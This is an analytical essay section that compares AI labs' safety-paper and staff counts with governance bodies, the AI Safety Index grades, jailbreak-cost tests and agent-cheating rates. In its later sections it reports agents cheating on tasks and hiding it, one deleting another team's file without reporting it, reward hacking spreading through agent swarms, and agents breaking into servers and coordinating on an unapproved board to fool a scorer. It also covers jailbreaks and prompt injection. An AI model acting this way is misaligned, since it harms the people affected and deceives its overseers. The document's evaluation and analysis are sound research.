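OpenAI has had both a council that only gives advice and a Safety and Security Committee that can reportedly hold back releases. Sam Altman left the committee in September 2024, when it became a board committee chaired by Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI said executives would brief the committee on safety tests of major models, and that the committee could delay a launch until the company had dealt with its concerns.

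OpenAI set up the second body, the Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, in October 2025. Its eight original members specialized in subjects such as mental health and child development, and their job was to advise on how ChatGPT affects its users. OpenAI said it remained responsible for the decisions.

| Test | Hendrycks at xAI | Safety and Security Committee | Well-being council |
|---|---|---|---|
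| Access to information | Some, partly through Kim | Briefings on safety tests | Unclear |
| Consultation before release | Unknown | Yes, for major models | No known requirement |
| Stop authority | None known | Yes, reportedly | No |
| Protection from removal | Unknown | Some, through board seats | Unknown |
| Freedom to speak | Considerable on policy, unclear on xAI | Limited by confidentiality | Unclear |
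| Time committed | Unknown | Part-time, hours unknown | Recurring meetings, hours unknown |

The committee has much more formal power, but outsiders can't easily tell how it uses it. Kolter has declined to say whether it has ever held back a release, citing the confidentiality of its work. It isn't clear whether the committee had any part in OpenAI's decision to shelve an Astra model in October 2026. A committee that never delays a release could be timid, or it could be so effective that staff fix problems before asking for its approval.

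The committee also depends on OpenAI for information. The two employees who warned about poor monitoring during tests wrote to executives. Even a committee with full authority to order a stop can't act on such a warning if nobody passes it on. Hendrycks may have known more about some problems at xAI because an engineer told him about them directly, though he could do much less about them.

The well-being council has less power than the committee, but that isn't necessarily a fault. A psychologist can help design better parental controls without being able to veto a product, and most companies would refuse to give eight outside academics a veto. The council is misleading only if people take its existence as evidence that someone independent has approved the product.

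A lab could make its advisers a better indicator of its commitment to safety without giving them a veto. It could publish the terms of their appointment, including what they have a right to see and whether they have signed a non-disparagement agreement. It could also promise to announce, within a week of each launch, whether any adviser objected. A lab that usually follows its advisers' advice would rarely have an objection to announce, while one that wanted only a famous name on its website would have to disclose each time it ignored the adviser. The lab would also have to let its advisers correct the announcement, because otherwise it could leave their objections out.

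## Whether the counts match how labs and their models behave

If safety papers and safety staff are good evidence of commitment, labs with more of them should usually do better when outsiders grade their practices or test their models. By December 2026, there was enough public evidence for a rough check on Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The Summer 2026 edition uses 37 indicators in six domains to grade the four labs as well as Meta, the French company Mistral, and the Chinese companies Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai.

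| Domain | Indicators | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | C+ | C+ | C+ | D− |
| Current harms | 9 | B− | C | C | F |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | B− | C+ | C | D |
| Existential safety | 4 | D+ | D+ | D | F |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | B | C | C− | F |
| Information sharing | 10 | B+ | B− | B− | D |
| Overall | 37 | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) | F (0.65) |

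The institute's staff collected public evidence up to June 3, 2026, and sent the nine companies a survey, which five answered. xAI didn't answer, for the first time since the first edition. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the domains they knew best. An A is worth 4.0 points, a B 3.0 and so on down to 0 for an F, and a plus or minus changes the grade by about 0.3 points. The institute averages the experts' grades in each domain, then averages the six domain scores.

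The letter grades make some gaps look smaller than they are and others look larger. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both got a C, but OpenAI was 0.02 points short of a C+ and DeepMind was 0.01 above a C−. xAI missed a D− by 0.05. Answering the survey is one of the ten information-sharing indicators. If the experts weighted all ten equally, raising xAI's grade on that indicator from an F to an A would have added 4.0 / 60, or about 0.07, to its overall score. That would have been enough for a D−, though xAI would still have been far behind the other three.

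The Index relies mostly on what companies disclose, and the institute says it often can't distinguish a lab with poor practices from one that is merely secretive. The experts' individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't see how much they disagreed.

### Papers and staff in the Index

Technical safety research, one of the four indicators in the existential safety domain, is measured by counting papers. Zach Stein-Perlman, who created the website AI Lab Watch, listed publications up to July 2025. The institute extended the list to May 2026 and added several companies. The list includes work that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm, such as interpretability research and tests for dangerous abilities. It leaves out capabilities research, model cards and papers on hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact).

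| Year | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | Alibaba Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 7 | 13 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 11 | 11 | 12 | 5 | 1 |
| 2025 | 20 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 2 |
| 2026 (to May) | 8 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 46 | 40 | 28 | 9 | 4 |

The other four companies, including xAI, had no papers on the list.

Each expert sees these totals next to the evidence for the other three indicators and decides how much they matter, without a set formula. If the four indicators in the domain and the six domains were weighted equally, the paper count would determine about 4% of a company's overall score. Going from an F to an A on it would add only 0.17 points.

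The survey produced almost no figures on safety staffing. It asked companies how many full-time technical staff worked on each safety research team, counting each person once and separating immediate product safety from longer-term research. If they had all answered, this would probably have been the best comparison of safety staffing available. But only Z.ai gave a number, "10+", and those people worked on product safety. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams without giving their size.

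The Future of Life Institute says there is no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, so the experts may have marked xAI down for its staffing even without a headcount.

### Two tests of models

In July 2026, the AI research nonprofit FAR.AI tested the safeguards of four models. It estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000. The cost was less than $300 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5.

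FAR.AI warns that a model that withstands its test isn't necessarily secure, because the test used only some of the attacks that exist and its estimates assume an attacker who makes little effort. Gemini 3.1 Pro was older than Fable 5, which may explain part of the difference. But FAR.AI says defenses already exist against every type of attack that worked, and that other labs use them in their products.

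In December the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One test measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

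| Model | Lab | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

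The small differences are uncertain. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, and its cofounder Zico Kolter chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Faisal reports that Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy. There is no sign that it favored OpenAI, but OpenAI's lead over Anthropic would be more convincing if a group without these ties found the same result. Bias is less likely to explain the much larger gap between those two labs and xAI.

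### Comparing the rankings

The table compares the number of safety papers each lab published at conferences, using any-author counting, with the three outside assessments. The Gray Swan results are for GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Neon and Grok 4.7. Each lab's rank is in parentheses.

| Lab | Safety papers | AI Safety Index | FAR.AI: cost to break | Gray Swan: cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
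| Google DeepMind | 107 (1) | 2.01 (3) | Under $300 (3) | 8.0% (3) |
| OpenAI | 74 (2) | 2.28 (2) | Over $14,000 (tied for 1) | 0.8% (1) |
| Anthropic | 51 (3) | 2.66 (1) | Over $14,000 (tied for 1) | 4.1% (2) |
| xAI | Provisional (4) | 0.65 (4) | $58 (4) | 50.9% (4) |

xAI's rank for papers is provisional. Any-author counting might credit it with some papers that its employees contributed to, but it would need at least 52 to overtake Anthropic. That seems very unlikely when the Index's list has none from xAI at all.

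The formula for the Spearman correlation, here on a scale from −1 to 1, is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of labs and d is the difference between a lab's two ranks. With four labs, n(n² − 1) is 60.

The rank differences between papers and the Index, in table order, are 2, 0, 2 and 0. Their squares add up to 8, so the correlation is 1 − 48/60 = 0.2. For papers and Gray Swan, the differences are 2, 1, 1 and 0, and their squares add up to 6, which gives a correlation of 1 − 36/60 = 0.4. The correlation between papers and FAR.AI's results is about 0.3, after adjusting for the tie.

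These numbers are too weak to show that paper counts predict anything. Four labs can be ordered in only 24 ways, so even perfect agreement would occur by chance one time in 24. A correlation of at least 0.4 would occur in nine of the 24 orderings, and one of at least 0.2 in eleven.

The positive correlations also depend entirely on xAI. Without it, the ranking by papers is the exact reverse of the ranking by the Index, a correlation of −1, and the correlation with Gray Swan's results is −0.5. The number of conference papers is therefore not a useful guide to which of the other three labs, all of which publish a lot of safety research, does better. Three labs are too few to conclude that publishing more makes a lab worse.

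The result would look quite different with another count. The earlier data from Strauss and colleagues rank the labs by safety papers and by citations to those papers, and the Index has its own list. Strauss and colleagues didn't track xAI, so the table puts it last on their measures too, by assumption.

| Count | Order of the top three | Correlation with Index | Correlation with Gray Swan |
|---|---|---|---|
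| Conference papers, any author | DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Strauss and colleagues, papers | DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| The Index's own list | Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Strauss and colleagues, citations | Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind | 1.0 | 0.8 |

With four counts and so few labs, one count was likely to match well by luck, so the results don't show that citations are the best measure. The order by citations also depends on whether OpenAI's InstructGPT paper counts as safety research. Including it would have put OpenAI first and swapped the two correlations in the last row.

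Comparing all nine companies in the Index is a better test than comparing four. The rank correlation between their paper totals on the Index's list and their overall scores is about 0.9, which would rarely happen by chance. Most of the correlation comes from the difference between companies that publish a fair amount of safety research and those that publish almost none. The four companies with the most papers also have the four highest scores.

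The correlation between paper counts and grades across the nine companies is about 0.8 in the current harms domain, which includes results on safety benchmarks and is therefore closer to how models behave. The exceptions include Z.ai, which had no papers on the list and got a C−, and Meta, which had nine and got a D−. But the companies that publish the most are also among the richest and most closely watched, so money or public pressure could explain both the papers and the grades.

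### How circular the comparison is

Agreement between the Index and a paper count is partly circular because the experts see a paper count before they grade. Removing the whole existential safety domain, which includes the count, from the published scores changes the four labs' results to roughly 2.9 for Anthropic, 2.4 for OpenAI, 2.2 for Google DeepMind and 0.7 for xAI. The order stays the same, so the paper count can't be determining it.

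That doesn't remove all of the circularity. A lab that publishes a lot gives the experts more to read about its tests, safeguards and plans, which raises its grades in several of the Index's domains. A secretive lab with equally good practices would have fewer papers and lower grades. FAR.AI and Gray Swan avoid this problem because they test the models directly.

### Differences within one lab

A count of a lab's papers or staff gives one number for the whole lab, but the lab's models can behave very differently from each other. In Gray Swan's test, Google's models cheated in 8.0% to 62.8% of runs, depending on the model. A single count for Google DeepMind can't explain that variation, because the count is the same for every model.

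The choice of model can reverse the comparison. Using Gemini 3.8 Flash instead of Gemini 4 Neon to represent Google would move Google from third to last, behind xAI, and lower the correlation between conference papers and Gray Swan's results from 0.4 to −0.2. Using any Gemini 4 model would leave the order unchanged, because their rates were all between 8.0% and 19.5%.

Using each lab's leading model is reasonable for judging what the lab can achieve. For judging harm to users, an average weighted by each model's usage might be better, since people may use a cheap model far more than an expensive one. That average would also be better evidence of commitment, because a lab that protects only its most prominent model may care mainly about its reputation. Labs would have to publish usage figures for each model to make the calculation possible.

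The result also depends on which test is used. According to Faisal, Google's newest models were among the strongest in Gray Swan's test of indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for an agent in material that it reads. Google, the lab with the most safety papers, would have done much better in a comparison based on that test.

### Behavior, skill and commitment

A developer with no commitment to safety can still produce a well-behaved model, either because it is skilled or because good behavior sells. Businesses don't want agents that delete other teams' files, so OpenAI's low cheating rates probably pay for themselves and are weak evidence of commitment.

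Safeguards against biological and chemical weapons are somewhat better evidence, because few customers would notice if they were weak and some biologists would welcome fewer refusals. OpenAI did better than Google on these in Gray Swan's tests too. A single attempt to get past the chemical weapons safeguards worked 1.4% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% with Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the rates were 2.9% and 6.2%. But labs also have business reasons to prevent misuse, including the risk that a government will order their best product off the market. The US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 within days of its release in June 2026, citing national security.

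A lack of skill is unlikely to explain Google's result in FAR.AI's test, because the company publishes so much safety research. If defenses were available, as FAR.AI says, Google either gave them a low priority or decided that their drawbacks, perhaps slower answers or wrongly refused requests, were too great. Outsiders can't tell which. A lack of people who knew how to build the defenses is a more plausible explanation for xAI, which has a much smaller safety team.

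Good results in one setting may not carry over to another. Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five frontier models cheated when the UK AI Security Institute tested them on cyber tasks in July. Most didn't admit it when asked.

AI agents can cheat much more often in groups than alone. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate cheat, and 94% cheated if the teammate's work had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

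A lab's cheating rate therefore depends partly on how its customers use the model. About 1,200 of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's servers in July exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved message board, looking for ways to fool the test's automatic scorer, according to Faisal. A test of single agents could easily miss behavior like that.

### Decisions that cost something

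The Index also describes a few decisions in which safety conflicted with money or speed, and these fit the definition of commitment more closely than any test score does. Concerned about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model without restrictions and lost the contract. This is unusually clear evidence that a lab was willing to give up revenue, although the experts criticized some of Anthropic's other military work.

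However, according to the Future of Life Institute, the four companies with the most papers on the Index's list (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Anthropic weakened its pledge in 2026, after its total rose from 11 papers in 2024 to 20 in 2025.

A promise to pause only if every other lab does is weaker evidence of commitment than a pledge to pause alone, because it requires a lab to give up much less. Labs still have a respectable argument for dropping the pledge to pause alone, because if a careful lab pauses and reckless ones continue, the reckless ones may end up with the most capable models.

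The Index also covers who can stop a release. OpenAI's leaders can override the company's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that reviews test results and safeguards. It is unclear whether anyone at Google DeepMind can halt a deployment without top executives' agreement. OpenAI also told the institute that outside testers ran safety tests on its latest model after many OpenAI teams were already using it. A lab could change any of these arrangements without publishing a paper or hiring anyone.

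### The lab with the fewest safety staff

The counts do match the outside assessments for xAI. It had the fewest reported safety staff of the four labs, and it came last of the four in the Index, in FAR.AI's test and in the comparison of leading models in Gray Swan's test. If the three rankings were random and independent, a given lab would have a 1 in 64 chance of coming last in all of them.

The three assessments aren't fully independent, because the same weaknesses in a lab's safety work could hurt it in all of them. The Index also considered xAI's apparent lack of a safety team, so its agreement with the counts is partly circular. But FAR.AI and Gray Swan tested only the models, and they found large gaps. Grok 4.7 cheated about six times as often as Gemini 4 Neon, and breaking Grok 4.5 cost less than 1% of the estimated minimum for the two strongest models.

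The staffing figure is also for xAI in 2025, while FAR.AI and Gray Swan tested models from 2026, after several of the company's safety staff had left. xAI may have hired others since, but a new team would have had little time to change how the company trains its models.

xAI's small safety staff probably contributed to its results, since two or three people can't build and test safeguards for several kinds of attack at once. But the staffing and the results could also have the same cause. If Devin Kim's account is right, the executive responsible for safety at xAI thought it was useless, and ten more researchers reporting to him might not have made Grok much safer.
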